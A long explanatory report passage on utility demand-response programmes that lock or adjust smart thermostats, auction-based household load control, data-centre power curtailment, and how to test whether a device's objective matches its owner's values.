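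Each home makes a modest reduction in electricity demand. Google cites an average of 0.9 kW for Nest customers in one Michigan programme. *Tucker Carlson distorts Texas' smart thermostat energy conservation programs* (Mulder, 2021) reports that the San Antonio utility can get 128 MW from 150,000 thermostats, or about 0.85 kW each.

### What the manufacturer gains

Demand response helps manufacturers sell thermostats. Scientific American's *Electric utilities can now adjust your Nest thermostat to shift energy demand* describes early deals in which National Grid paid $100 of the Nest's $249 list price and Green Mountain Energy gave the thermostat away with one of its plans. Nest was negotiating with more utilities at the time. By the end of 2023, Google's demand response programme had more than 110 utility partners and over a million customers.

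Two of the early deals also paid households for the electricity they gave up during events. Reliant offered $0.80 per kWh, and Southern California Edison offered $1.25. Both payments are above the $0.45 at which the manufacturer's controller stops heating, but below the $2.25 that the family with the newborn would want.

Manufacturers can also influence what counts as discomfort. Stuart Lombard, founder of the thermostat maker ecobee, argues that people are comfortable across a range of temperature and humidity, rather than at a single set point. His company used that range to find "opportunities for incremental savings" in its software. He is probably right about most people. But widening the comfort band also lowers the discomfort the device records for each event, whether or not the occupants feel any better.

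Google reports that two Michigan customers barely noticed the events and would stay enrolled without payment. It discloses that it paid both for their interviews.

In Wisconsin, a thermostat's warning seems to have contradicted the utility's policy. In TMJ4's *Customers weigh comfort against savings in We Energies Smart Thermostat program*, a We Energies spokesman said that customers could override an event without losing any rewards. But Rosana Hernandez, a customer, said that when she tried to lower her temperature, her Nest displayed a warning that she might lose rewards. She left the setting alone, and about twenty minutes later the thermostat read 83 °F (28 °C).

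For *Strangers in the Room*, Seymour, Binns and colleagues (2020) surveyed 120 British owners of smart devices and interviewed 15 users. They connect the features that make a device "smart" with concerns about privacy, autonomy and disruption of the social order. They also note that private companies make most smart-home devices and tend to present them as solutions. In the same way, an enrolment prompt in the manufacturer's app can present an event as an easy way to earn money, while the person who will be too cold may never open the app.

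### A test event in Houston

On 16 June 2021, CenterPoint Energy, which runs Houston's electricity network, held a test event from 2 to 5 p.m. Texas law prevents CenterPoint from offering thermostat programmes directly to households, so it works through aggregators. It notified the aggregator EnergyHub, which changed the set points of thermostats in its Smart Savers Texas programme. EnergyHub could raise a setting by up to 4 °F (2.2 °C), and customers could opt out. CenterPoint runs these tests twice a year, but that week the state's grid operator was also asking Texans to save electricity. KPRC 2's *Local residents say smart thermostats were controlled remotely* includes statements from the companies involved.

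Karen Rogers said that her family's home in Galveston became noticeably hot and that her daughter saw the thermostat going up without her consent. Rogers found a "saving event" in its activity log that the utility had initiated, and she then opted out. She doubted that the event had helped, because the family seemed to use more electricity afterwards to get the house comfortable again. This rebound can cancel most of the energy saved, as in the example above, but the event can still relieve the grid if the extra use comes after the peak.

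Mulder also describes a Houston family who, according to the television station KHOU, "woke up sweating" after their thermostat went up to 78 °F (26 °C). The thermostat had come with a home security package, and EnergyHub recruits customers through security companies as well as manufacturers. Neither report dates a family's hot house to the Wednesday of the test, so the test may not explain both cases.

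The television host Tucker Carlson claimed that Texas power companies were adjusting people's thermostats "without their permission". Mulder rated this false. EnergyHub's customers accept the terms digitally and then get e-mails about their application. Chuck DeVore, a guest on Carlson's programme, agreed that people had to give permission but said few read the small print. Mulder could not find out why the Houston family didn't know they were enrolled.

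In return, customers got an entry for each event in a draw for $5,000 towards their energy bills. This makes it hard to infer how much they valued their comfort, because a household may have entered the free draw without thinking about having a warm afternoon. Turning down a direct offer of $20 for that afternoon would reveal something about the household's preferences.

### The Colorado lock of 2022

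A year later, on 30 August 2022, Xcel locked thousands of thermostats in Colorado for several hours while temperatures were above 90 °F (32 °C), and customers found they could not opt out. 9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time* reports that 22,190 of the company's 1.5 million customers in the state were enrolled in the programme, AC Rewards. Each received $100 for joining and $25 a year for staying.

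Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home and saw a message about an "energy emergency". The thermostat was locked at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C). Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* quotes him as saying that he had always been able to override such messages and had no idea that a lock was possible. Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, said this was the first lock in the programme's six years and attributed the emergency to an unexpected outage in Pueblo, hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning.

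Some customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88 °F (31 °C). The locked set point of 79 °F alone does not explain this, because a working air conditioner should restart when the thermostat reads 79. The equipment may have been too weak for the weather, the hot room may have been far from the thermostat, or Xcel may have been cycling the compressor.

Denver7 later spoke to Lisa Bledsoe of Greeley, whose house reached 80 °F that Tuesday. She thought her air conditioner had broken and paid $99 for a repair visit, in which the technician just turned it on. She was not one of the 22,190, but about ten years earlier she had joined an older Xcel programme, Saver's Switch, which uses a switch installed on the air conditioner. Denver7 reports that this programme had cycled hers without warning on a Saturday. That probably explains her trouble, although the dates don't quite fit. She learned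 only from the news that her air conditioner might have been off on purpose. A notification would have saved her the $99, which for most people is much more than avoiding a few warm hours is worth.

Another customer, Thomas Nunley, said that he had never joined AC Rewards or received any payment, yet Xcel had locked his thermostat. Xcel maintained that participation was voluntary. If Nunley was right, the lock was an error or an intrusion, and arguments about whether the terms were fair don't apply to him.

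Romine called the event "a bit uncomfortable for a short period of time" but very helpful. The effect is hard to judge because neither station reports how much power the event saved. If each home cut its use by the 0.9 kW that Google cites for Michigan, the total was about 20 MW. That may have helped a little, but it cannot have made up for the loss of a large power plant by itself.

### The Colorado report of 2026

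The Colorado woman mentioned earlier said in an August 2026 video that her thermostat, which was at 79 °F, had warned her not to lower the temperature. The Daily Dot could not verify her account.

Reports do not agree on which programme was involved. KLIF's *Could Your Utility Program Temporarily Seize Control Of Your Smart Thermostat?* (2026) identifies it as AC Rewards. The Daily Dot does not name a programme and gives the sign-on credit as about $50 to $150, while AC Rewards offers new customers in Colorado $100. Big 97.9's *Woman Blocked From Lowering Temperature By Thermostat Due To Grid Stress* (2026) is tagged "ai-assisted" in its page data. Several outlets retold the same video, so their reports are not independent evidence. The 2022 lock, which Xcel confirmed, is much better evidence of what a utility can do.

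The woman accepted that the programme was voluntary, but she wanted an easier way to opt out for households with infants or elderly people. One commenter replied that she had taken the money and now wanted back what she had signed away.

### Remote limits on heating

In winter, the utility lowers the set point instead of raising it. At 6 p.m. on a Tuesday in early 2026, Jim Sullivan's thermostat in Maple Valley dropped by 4 °F to 60 °F (16 °C). The Spokesman-Review reports that he hardly notices these adjustments in winter, though his home gets too hot a few times each summer. If he wants more heat, he presses the up button, and he said a programme without that option would be a "nonstarter".

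Lowering a thermostat relative to its current setting can make an already cool house cold enough to harm some occupants. Seattle's programme lowers the setting by up to 3 °F and has no minimum temperature. A healthy adult who normally keeps the house at 64 °F may not mind 61 °F (16 °C), but someone frail who keeps it at 64 °F to save money might already be too cold. A hard minimum of 18 °C (64 °F), like the one the example family sets for the baby's bedroom, would let most homes take part in the event while protecting people whose homes are already near that limit.

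Washington's utilities mostly rely on people's willingness to take part. Seattle City Light promises never to override an opt-out, and during a pilot, people opted out of about one event in five. In a Seattle Times questionnaire, 68 of the 70 respondents who had tried demand response or time-based prices supported them, many for environmental reasons, though people who answer such questionnaires may be unusually keen. Fewer than 10% of Puget Sound Energy's customers have joined its paid programmes, and one who stayed out said he didn't want "Big Brother" deciding when he should be warm.

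In Maryland, where the grid is at greater risk of blackouts, one utility forbids customers from overriding its adjustments to their air conditioners during emergencies and limits overrides at other times. The same rule would be harder to defend for heating, because pipes can burst in a cold house, in addition to the occupants getting cold.

In Germany, section 14a of the Energy Industry Act allows a local network operator to temporarily reduce the power that a heat pump or car charger draws, to prevent an overload. The rules that took effect in January 2024 cover new devices rated above 4.2 kW. The operator has to leave each device at least 4.2 kW, and the household pays lower network charges in exchange. If a heat pump delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity, 4.2 kW still provides 12.6 kW of heat, which is enough for many houses. The limit does not depend on indoor temperature,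 though, so a large, draughty house could still cool down.

The example household's 2 kW heat pump would be too small for the German rules to apply. The cold evening's limit of 1.5 kW for three devices together is far stricter than those rules permit.

In the winter of 2022–23, Enedis, which runs most of France's local electricity networks, suspended the midday period in which many electric water heaters switch on, so the tanks heated up at night instead. A full tank stays hot for hours, so a household that used little water in the morning had no reason to notice. A large family that emptied the tank before lunch might have had to wait until the next day for more hot water. The effect of the same command therefore depended on the household, much as a lower set point affects a well-insulated house less than a leaky one.

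### When a lock is a mismatch

Utilities defend locks by pointing out that customers agreed to them, received payment and avoided something worse. Blackouts are a real possibility, and they stop air conditioning altogether, even for people who never took a payment. In August 2025, Xcel Energy told Coloradans that if it had to cut their power, it would do so in rotating areas to avoid a longer outage.

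An emergency is also when people most want to override the adjustment. If every household may opt out, each gains by staying cool while the others cut back, and if most opt out, the power goes out. A household can therefore sensibly prefer a rule that binds everyone, including itself. This argument fits AC Rewards imperfectly because the program bound only about 1.5% of Xcel's Colorado customers, while the rest could use as much power as they liked.

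Critics question how well customers understood what they had agreed to. Techdirt's *Colorado Residents Lose Control Of Their ‘Smart’ Thermostats* (2022) argues that news coverage made it "pretty clear" that people didn't know what they had joined. The sales material gives this criticism some support. Xcel told 9NEWS that customers could opt out except in rare system emergencies. But EnergyHub, on an enrolment page for AC Rewards that was online in August 2026, tells customers that they will "stay in complete control" and can leave any event at any time. An older Google page for Xcel customers mentions "critical" events at any hour, but adds that people can stop participating by changing the temperature.

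The full terms may not settle the question either, because there is more than one set. Colorado Springs Utilities' *Program Terms and Conditions* binds participants to the utility's tariffs, the programme's rules and the device provider's terms. Xcel Energy's Minnesota terms can change at any time. In *Data Request No. 1-24* (2019), the company told South Dakota's regulator that it would take back the $75 sign-up credit from anyone who left within twelve months.

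A complaint on the day of a lock does not by itself show that the device has the wrong objective. Suppose a lock causes the family with the newborn 8 degree-hours of discomfort, which they would value at $24 to avoid. AC Rewards pays $25 a year and had one lock in its first six years, so the discomfort averages $4 a year. The family could know all this, enrol, come out ahead and still be furious during the lock, even though they had agreed to the discomfort. But if Xcel locked the thermostat twice a summer, the discomfort would come to $48 a year and they would be better off not enrolling.

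The useful test is whether the household would have accepted the deal if it had understood the lock and known how often to expect one. If it would have refused, the thermostat's objective differs from the household's, even if the signature is valid. Talarico's objection seems to be of this kind, since he said that he had not signed up to lose so much control, even "once in a blue moon".

Consent can also go out of date. A couple who joined three years ago may now have a baby or a sick parent in the house, but the thermostat still applies the terms they accepted then. Lusson (2020), writing for the National Consumer Law Center in *Smart Thermostats*, notes that some people are home all day because of age or disability, and some change the temperature for health reasons. For them a price per degree-hour is misleading, because one very hot hour might put someone in hospital when several mildly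 warm hours would not.

Some remedies would cost the utility little. Bledsoe told Denver7 that customers should at least get a notification, and Romine agreed that communication could improve. Utilities could also limit how hot or cold a home may get during any event, or ask each year whether anyone in the home is especially vulnerable to heat or cold. The Minnesota terms let Xcel remove customers who opt out too often, but they don't exempt homes with infants or with elderly or ill residents from mandatory events.

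## Deciding which devices lose power, and why a computer may be shut down

When a utility lowers a thermostat, it chooses which device will use less electricity. If it instead limits the power a whole house may draw, a controller inside the house has to choose. The simplest method is a fixed ranking, such as powering the heating first, then the car, then the computer. A ranking can't adjust for a living room that is already warm or a car that is nearly charged, so since the 1990s engineers have also tried auctions. Each device submits a bid listing how much power it will take at each price, and the controller looks for the price at which the bids add up to the power available.

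### HomeBots

Ygge and Akkermans (1996), in *Power Load Management as a Computational Market*, designed an auction of this kind. In their simulations it settled within a few rounds, even with about a thousand electrical loads. Ygge, Akkermans and colleagues (1999), in *The HOMEBOTS System and Field Test*, describe a fuller version. A small program, called an agent, represents each load and tries to maximise

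v(r) + m

- r is the power the load receives in each of the coming time slots.
- v(r) is the value of that power in money. It depends on the customer's contract, the state of the load (such as how hot the water is) and predictions of how much the customer will use.
- m is the money the agent has after paying for the power.

The paper calls this sum the agent's utility function. This report calls it an objective, because somebody has to write v on the customer's behalf and may get it wrong.

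An auctioneer program sends out a price for each time slot, and every agent returns the amount it would buy or sell at those prices. If demand exceeds supply in a slot, the auctioneer raises that slot's price and collects new amounts. When the auction settles, the last kilowatt-hour used by each load that can adjust its power smoothly is worth the market price, so moving power from one such load to another would not raise the total value.

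Pricing each slot separately lets a water heater buy its power later. The 1999 paper simulates four hours with one producer, nine water heaters, a public building and a group of loads whose power use doesn't depend on the price and peaks in the second hour. Each heater's contract allows the utility to switch it off for a limited time, so v is zero while the utility stays within that limit and very negative once it exceeds it. The auction moved as much heating as it could out of the second hour, and the price in that hour fell.

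Ygge and colleagues cite a proof that the result is the best possible allocation for the given time slots and information. But the proof assumes that every v is correct, so if an engineer undervalues a machine, the auction will find the best allocation for the wrong values. The researchers expected such auctions to suit heating, washing machines and rechargeable batteries, and remarked that few customers would want a television or microwave to switch off suddenly. Their field test in southeast Sweden measured how quickly and reliably the agents could communicate over the power lines, so it is good evidence that the messages arrived in time, but not that customers liked the outcome.

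### PowerMatcher

The Energy research Centre of the Netherlands developed a similar system, PowerMatcher, which arranges the auction as a tree. Device agents send their bids to a local matcher, which adds them up and passes the total upwards. The matcher at the top finds the price at which supply equals demand and sends it back down. Each device then looks up that price in its bid to find how much power it may use. Bids don't have to include the reason a device needs power, which protects privacy but also means that nobody higher up can notice a poorly chosen bid.

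Hommelberg, Warmer and colleagues describe how the system could keep a house within its connection's limit. The local matcher caps the household's combined bid at that limit before passing it on. A network operator can also add bids to reduce peaks, and a "guardian" agent can raise the local price when a line is close to its limit. The household's devices respond to that price the same way whether it reflects scarce electricity or an operator's intervention.

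A typical PowerMatcher auction covers 1 to 15 minutes. If someone turns up the thermostat just after an auction, the heating may have to wait for the next one, or it will disturb the balance reached in the auction. Hommelberg and colleagues propose letting devices revise their bids as soon as their situation changes. A computer could use the same feature to raise its bid when a long job starts.

The prices in PowerMatcher's demonstrations were artificial. Such prices can still balance supply and demand, but a bid of 0.40 on an invented scale is not evidence that anybody would pay 40 cents.

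### The Olympic Peninsula trial

From April 2006 to March 2007, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory ran an electricity auction every five minutes for homes in Washington and Oregon. *Pacific Northwest GridWise Testbed Demonstration Projects* (Hammerstrom, Ambrosio and colleagues, 2007) reports the results. The project recruited 112 homes and divided them almost equally into a control group and one group each paying a fixed price, a price that varied by time of day, and a real-time price. It managed the homes as if they shared one power line with an office building, five municipal water pumps, and real and simulated generators.

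Residents on the real-time price did not have to name an amount of money. They chose a temperature and one of seven settings that ran from "maximum economy" to "no price reaction", and software calculated the bids. For a house colder than its set point, the formula is equivalent to

bid = P + k · σ · (Tset − T) ÷ (Tset − Tmin)

- P is the average electricity price over the past 24 hours, and σ is the standard deviation of the price over the same period, a measure of how much it varied.
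- T is the current temperature, Tset the temperature the resident asked for and Tmin the lowest the setting allows.
- k is a number from 1 to 3 that depends on the setting. A higher k makes the bid rise faster as the house cools.

After each auction, the software also moved the thermostat's set point to the temperature at which the house's bid would have equalled the market price. Suppose P is 7.5 cents per kWh, σ is 2.5 cents, the resident asks for 70 °F (21 °C) and the house is at 68 °F. The auction settles at 9 cents.

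| Setting | k | Largest drop allowed | Bid per kWh | New set point | Heating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum economy | 1 | 10 °F | 8.0¢ | 64 °F | waits |
| Balanced economy | 2 | 10 °F | 8.5¢ | 67 °F | waits |
| Balanced comfort | 2 | 5 °F | 9.5¢ | 68.5 °F | runs |
| Maximum comfort | 3 | 5 °F | 10.5¢ | 69 °F | runs |

The formula is easy for residents to use, but its bids depend on recent prices as well as on how much the residents value heat. On a day when the price varies little, σ might be only 0.2 cents per kWh. A price 0.2 cents above average would then lower the set point on maximum economy by the full 10 °F, to avoid paying an extra 0.4 cents to run a 2 kW heat pump for an hour. Few people who choose "economy" would want that. Hammerstrom and colleagues observed that the thermostats reacted to smaller price differences on such days.

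About 67% of the recorded thermostat settings were in the balanced range, where the project had set every real-time thermostat at the start. The count includes those initial settings, so it's weak evidence of what residents wanted. Another 22% were "no price reaction". Some residents had a setting that heated the house up to 3 °F above the set point when electricity was cheap. Several complained that their homes were too warm in the middle of the night in winter, and the project advised them to choose a different setting.

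The water heaters had no water-temperature sensors, so they couldn't bid. When the price was above average, the software switched them off at random, with a probability that rose with the price and with the resident's preference for economy. An empty tank was therefore as likely to be switched off as a full one. After an early fault in the water-heater controls, several residents refused to let the price affect their hot water and never changed their minds.

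The project limited the shared line to 500 kW for most of the autumn and 750 kW for the winter. The auction kept the line within its limit in all but one five-minute period, when the load reached 520 kW. The researchers estimate that peak demand fell by up to 20% under the lower limit and about 5% under the higher one. At weekly peaks, the line carried an average of 30% less under the lower limit and 19% less under the higher one, but generators accounted for part of that reduction. Communications were patchy, and each auction left out any home whose meter had not reported in the previous five minutes, so a real line would have carried some load that the auction missed.

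Real-time customers saved an estimated 27% on electricity compared with the control group, while using about the same amount. Much of the heating moved to the early morning, when prices were lowest. The project funded the residents' accounts, which could not go below zero. The trial therefore shows that people will accept automatic bidding when they can override it and have nothing to lose, but not how they would react to a large bill.

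The question of shutting down a computer did not arise in the trial, because the project bid $9,999 per megawatt-hour, far above any other bid, for lights, refrigerators and other equipment it did not control. A desktop computer would have been in this group and kept its power.

### A job worth $20 and a bid of 20 cents

In the example household, the computer has to bid because the three devices would together draw 3.8 kW during an hour when the house is limited to 3.5 kW.

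| Device | Power wanted | Bid per kWh | Value of the hour according to the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat pump | 2.0 kW | $0.45 | $0.90 |
| Car charger | 1.5 kW | $0.30 | $0.45 |
| Computer | 0.3 kW | $0.20 | $0.06 |

At any price between $0.20 and $0.30, the heat pump and charger take exactly 3.5 kW and the computer gets no power. The controller counts this as a loss of 6 cents. Charging the car 0.3 kW slower would have put 0.3 kWh less in its battery, which the controller counts as a loss of 9 cents, so it shuts down the computer instead.

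The computer was nine hours into a ten-hour job, rendering a video its owner has promised to a client. The job has to start again, which costs her $20. She would gladly have given up 9 cents' worth of charging to avoid this.

The $0.20 was a factory default for idle office equipment. It may be a fair price for a monitor nobody is looking at, but it was set without regard to the job.

Raising the bid whenever the processor is busy would be a poor fix for the default, because a virus scan keeps the processor busy but can easily be repeated, while a half-written letter uses almost no processing power and may be impossible to recover. Better information can come from the program doing the work, which can report whether it has anything unsaved, or from the owner, who can mark a job as one that mustn't stop.

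A price per kilowatt-hour also misrepresents this loss. A car that gets 0.3 kWh less can make it up later, and each missing kilowatt-hour costs its owner about the same as the one before. The computer's job loses its whole $20 value in the first second without power, and nothing more in the rest of the hour. The correct bid would be $20 ÷ 0.3 kWh, or about $67 per kWh, for a one-hour cut, and $4,000 per kWh for a one-minute cut. If the bid were $67, the controller would treat a one-minute cut as a loss of 33 cents, and would shut the computer down to avoid losing 50 cents' worth of heat somewhere else.

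A bid can instead include a fixed cost for stopping, plus a cost for each hour of delay. HomeBots could already represent such a fixed cost, since its water heaters had a large penalty that applied in full as soon as the utility broke a contract. The computer's fixed cost would be $20, so the controller would slow the car's charging.

The fixed cost also depends on how the job runs. If repeating ten hours of work costs $20, each hour is worth $2. A program that saves its progress every 15 minutes, a practice called checkpointing, would lose at most 50 cents' worth of work. If the controller gave a minute's warning and the program could save within that time, the job would lose almost nothing beyond the hour of delay. A warning could therefore help nearly as much as a perfect bid, and it requires no estimate of what the work is worth.

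Washing machines and dishwashers also have jobs that have to run whole. Ramkumar, Abdelghany and Tindemans (2021), in *Coordination of Heterogeneous Deferrable Loads using the F-MBC Mechanism*, note that ordinary real-time auctions perform poorly with machines that can't be interrupted. In the method they test, a machine bids only for permission to start, and once started it runs to the end. A forecast of prices determines the highest price it should accept:

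highest price = (expected cost of waiting − expected cost of the rest of the run) ÷ energy used in the first period

Suppose a full dishwasher run is expected to cost 30 cents if the machine waits. If it starts now, the part of the run after the first quarter-hour is expected to cost 10 cents. Starting now therefore costs no more than waiting if the first quarter-hour costs at most 20 cents. If the machine uses 0.5 kWh in that time, it should start at any price up to 40 cents per kWh.

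Ramkumar and colleagues simulated five days in which 1,000 washing machines and 1,000 dishwashers became available each day. Generating the electricity cost 6.3% more than it would have under the best possible schedule. The method worked well when the researchers altered the machines' programmes to draw the most power at the start, and less well when the machines drew little power at first. This is probably because each auction covers only the next 15 minutes and so includes only the small first load of each machine, which allows too many machines to start before their heavy loads begin.

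### Restarts for updates

Computers already interrupt their owners for reasons other than a power shortage. Many security updates need a restart, and an automatic restart can destroy unsaved work just as a power cut can. Microsoft has a good reason to want updates installed soon, since an unprotected computer can be used to attack others. In 2018 it announced that Windows 10 would use a trained model to predict a suitable time to restart, so that a computer would not restart when its owner had only stepped away to get a coffee.

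This is a better rule than checking only whether anybody has touched the keyboard. But it uses the owner's predicted return time as a proxy for how much a restart will disrupt her work. If she leaves a video rendering overnight and won't be back for eight hours, the rule strongly favors restarting her computer, even though that would interrupt the render.

Windows 11 can also schedule updates for when the region's electricity produces lower carbon emissions, if the computer is plugged in and regional data are available. Most owners would probably approve or at least not mind. But these updates need the same protection for work in progress, because emissions may be lowest at a time when a restart would be very disruptive to the person using the computer.

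### Slowing jobs in a data centre

Operators of large computing clusters can ask their customers in advance how much delay each job can stand. Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025), in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, tested this at a commercial data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. Their cluster had 256 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the work in training and running AI models. Each job had one of four labels:

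- Flex 0: no loss of speed.
- Flex 1: up to 10% slower on average over three to six hours.
- Flex 2: up to 25% slower.
- Flex 3: up to 50% slower.

The software, made by the company Emerald AI, can cap the processors' power, pause a job, or give it fewer processors. Before each event, the researchers measured how much every job slowed as its power fell. A simulator used these measurements to find a plan that met the power target without breaking any job's limit. One family of plans disturbed as few jobs as possible by starting with the most flexible. Another spread the slowdown across the jobs in proportion to their labels. Training jobs saved their progress before the software paused them.

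On 1 and 3 May 2025, during peak demand at two local utilities, the cluster cut its power use by 25% for three hours. Power use fell over 15 minutes and later rose over another 15, then stayed below its earlier level to avoid creating a new peak. In a separate test modelled on a 2020 emergency in California, the software cut power use by 15% and then by another 10%. The researchers report that across 33 experiments with 212 jobs, no job slowed by more than its limit allowed.

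The labels avoid both errors in the household example because they describe the job instead of the machine and let customers rule out interruption without putting a price on it. But they work only if enough jobs are flexible. In one of the test mixes, 14 of the 32 groups of processors ran Flex 0 jobs. If all the groups drew equal power, the other 18 would have had to cut their power use by about 44% to reduce the total by 25%.

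Ten of the paper's fifteen authors work for Emerald AI, and the rest work for its partners in the trial. The team chose the jobs and assigned the labels after consulting people in the industry, so no customer had to decide whether to accept a slower job. The researchers measured only the GPUs' power, not that of the cooling and other equipment. The trial is strong evidence that software can follow a power target on a cluster of this size, but weaker evidence that paying customers would offer the flexibility. If customers give up nothing by choosing a Flex 0 label, nearly all of them have a reason to choose it. Colangelo and colleagues therefore suggest rewarding flexible customers with lower prices or better access to computing.

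### Texas's rules for large computing loads

Texas has gone further and made some power cuts compulsory. Utility Dive reports that Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, requires data centres and other large, non-critical customers on the state's transmission grid to accept cuts when the grid operator has to disconnect customers in an emergency. The law also created a voluntary programme in which customers with loads of 75 MW or more can reduce demand or switch to backup generators at a utility's request.

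A data centre that connects beside an existing power station faces stricter terms. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* explains the first disputed case, which the state's Public Utility Commission decided on 24 July 2026. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, had planned a 260 MW AI data centre beside a 265.5 MW wind farm, in partnership with Google. In a transmission emergency, the data centre must disconnect completely, without payment, within 30 minutes of the grid operator's instruction. The operator must give an hour's notice "when practicable". The data centre also cannot join any paid demand-response programme.

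The wind farm already had another large data centre with a similar obligation beside it. The companies argued that requiring both to stop counted the same wind farm twice, since 525.5 MW of demand would have to disconnect to free 265.5 MW of supply. The commission replied that if only one stopped, the other would use the wind power, and none of it would reach the public grid.

Crusoe also warned that 30-minute shutdowns could damage hardware and lose data. The commission treated this as a commercial risk the company had voluntarily accepted in return for a faster connection. That is harsh for a customer whose service must run continuously, but half an hour should be enough for most training jobs to save their progress. Hardware damage is a more serious objection, and the Phoenix trial does not help settle it because the cluster there cut its power use by only a quarter.

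The rules were still developing in the second half of 2026. In March the commission voted to publish a draft rule for connecting new loads of 75 MW or more. Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* describes the draft's financial and disclosure requirements as substantial. On 3 August the governor ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect, and the grid operator postponed the next phase of its connection study. White & Case notes that the audit collects information and does not change the rules. The conditions in the July order therefore still applied, and the commission must review them in three to five years.

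Unlike an auction, the Texas rule doesn't depend on what each job is worth. This makes it easier to enforce, because a company can't escape it by exaggerating the value of its work. The company can use the notice period to find the cheapest way to stop.

### When many devices respond together

A sensible choice for one household can cause trouble if every household makes it. Suppose 100,000 homes each need two hours of car charging at 1.5 kW between midnight and six. If they spread the charging evenly, they draw 50 MW for all six hours. If every charger has a midnight timer, they draw 150 MW for two hours and then nothing. Each car is ready by morning either way, so no owner has a reason to change the timer.

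Thermostats with the same factory schedule can worsen peak demand by turning on the heating at the same time. Belshaw's *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats* quotes a Cornell University news report on research by the engineers Lee and Zhang, who found that most owners keep the default settings, which turn the heating on before dawn, when solar power is unavailable. According to the report, the combined effect made peak demand nearly 50% worse. Lee pointed out that fossil-fuel power stations might then have to meet the peak, which could cancel some of the environmental benefit of electric heating.

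Lower prices at fixed hours can cause the same problem. Ygge and colleagues warned that if each device moved separately to the cheapest hour, the peak would move there too. On the Olympic Peninsula, demand from homes whose prices changed at set times jumped abruptly at the start and end of the expensive period. On autumn weekends, when people got up later, that schedule may have made the morning peak worse. Demand was smoother in homes whose prices changed every five minutes.

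Real-time prices can also make demand swing back and forth. Suppose a thousand 2 kW heat pumps share a line that can carry 1 MW. The operator sets a price of 50 cents if the line was overloaded in the last period and 20 cents if it wasn't. All the heat pumps run at 20 cents and stop at 50 cents, so their demand alternates between 2 MW and zero and is never the 1 MW the line could supply.

An auction avoids this mistake because it sets the price from the current bids. But a long shortage leaves all the houses cold at once, so they all bid high when power returns, then all stop once they are warm. Ramkumar and colleagues cite an earlier study that found oscillation when an auction coordinated a population of thermostats. Something like the first half of this cycle happened on the Olympic Peninsula during a week of severe weather in December 2006. Few houses were warm enough to wait, so the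 auction had less effect on demand. When the project raised the line's limit that Friday, demand stayed above its estimated normal level for nearly half a day.

Designers can reduce the swings by making devices less alike. When bids depend on indoor temperature, the coldest house gets power first, and random switching kept the water heaters from all acting at once. The Phoenix cluster's slow return to full power has a similar purpose. A manufacturer could also give each thermostat a slightly different start time, and its owner would lose at most a few minutes of warmth.

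### Bids and income

All the devices in a house bid with the same household's money, so the family's income does not affect the comparison if the heat pump bids $0.45 and the car bids $0.30. Income does affect comparisons between houses, because a bid reflects both how much a household needs the power and how easily it can pay.

Suppose two households want the last kilowatt-hour. One bids $2.00 to heat a spare room. The other, which can't afford more, bids $0.60 to heat a frail grandmother's bedroom. The auction gives the power to the higher bidder. This is the best allocation under the HomeBots objective, v(r) + m, which counts a dollar as equally valuable to everybody. But if a dollar matters four times as much to the poorer household, its bid represents as much benefit as a $2.40 bid from the richer one, so the poorer household should have received the power.

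This difference remains under the Olympic Peninsula formula, though it is harder to see. Two houses with the same setting, set point and temperature submit the same bid, whatever their incomes. But people who worry about money are more likely to choose "economy". With the prices in the earlier example, a house on maximum economy bids 10 cents per kWh when it is 10 °F too cold, while a house on maximum comfort bids that much when it is only 1.7 °F too cold.

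The trial can't show how poorer households would fare. Applicants had to own their homes and have broadband, which in 2006 excluded many people on low incomes. The project also based the money in each account partly on the home's past electricity use, so heavy users started with larger budgets.

Money bids do have an advantage over asking people how much they need the power. If claiming urgent need is free, people will exaggerate, and the controller can't identify the grandmother's bedroom. A price makes exaggeration expensive. A poorer family might also prefer cash to an hour of heat, and they can choose it if the scheme pays households for giving up power, but not if it only charges the winning bidders.

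One compromise is to guarantee each home enough power for essential needs, much as the German rules leave every controlled heat pump at least 4.2 kW, and auction the rest. The grandmother's bedroom would then stay warm however little her family could bid. Another is to give every household equal credits to spend on power during shortages, which a family could save for the hours that matter most to it. Equal credits would remove the advantage of a high income, but poorer families are more likely to live in draughty houses, which would use up the credits sooner than well-insulated ones.

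## Testing an objective before the device acts on it

The 20-cent bid that shut down the computer was wrong from the day the controller arrived, but it did no harm until power ran short. An ordinary trial would probably have missed it, because two different objectives can lead to the same action in every common situation.

The heating has the same problem. As before, skipping an hour saves 2 kWh and loses 1.5 degree-hours of comfort, so a controller heats when a kilowatt-hour costs less than 0.75 times the price it puts on a degree-hour. The device shipped with that price set at $0.60, and the family with the newborn would set it at $3.00, so they disagree only when electricity costs between $0.45 and $2.25 per kWh. Suppose the price rises into that range on three evenings in a heating season of 150. A trial on 14 evenings picked at random would miss all three about 74% of the time. Adding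 more evenings with cheaper electricity wouldn't help, because the device and the family would both choose to heat on those evenings.

Engineers often test a reward by training a controller on it and watching what happens. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, point out that this takes a lot of computing and can lead engineers to fit the reward to one algorithm or one simulated environment. A more direct test finds situations in which a wrong objective would lead to a different choice, and checks what the device would do in them.

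### A driving test for objectives

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) set out to design a "driver's test" for machines, a short set of questions that separates aligned devices from misaligned ones. They call a device aligned to within ε if, from every starting situation, its behaviour is worth at most ε less to the person than the best possible behaviour. If ε is zero, the alignment is exact.

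Both sides have to reveal something. In the simplest version, the person knows her own weights, and the device answers one of four kinds of question:

- What are its weights? One answer is enough.
- What score does it give a particular situation? Each answer gives one equation, so the tester needs at most as many answers as there are weights.
- How good does it expect a situation or action to be in the long run? The tester can work back from these answers to the scores.
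- Which of two courses of events does it prefer?

The method depends on two assumptions: that the device always takes an action that scores best under its own objective, and that this objective is a weighted sum of the same measurable features as the person's objective, such as degree-hours and dollars.

To build the test, a program goes through the situations and compares the person's best action with each worse one. Each comparison sets a condition on the device's weights, because the better action has to score higher. The program then discards every condition that follows from the others. For the family with the newborn and the four electricity prices considered earlier, the conditions are:

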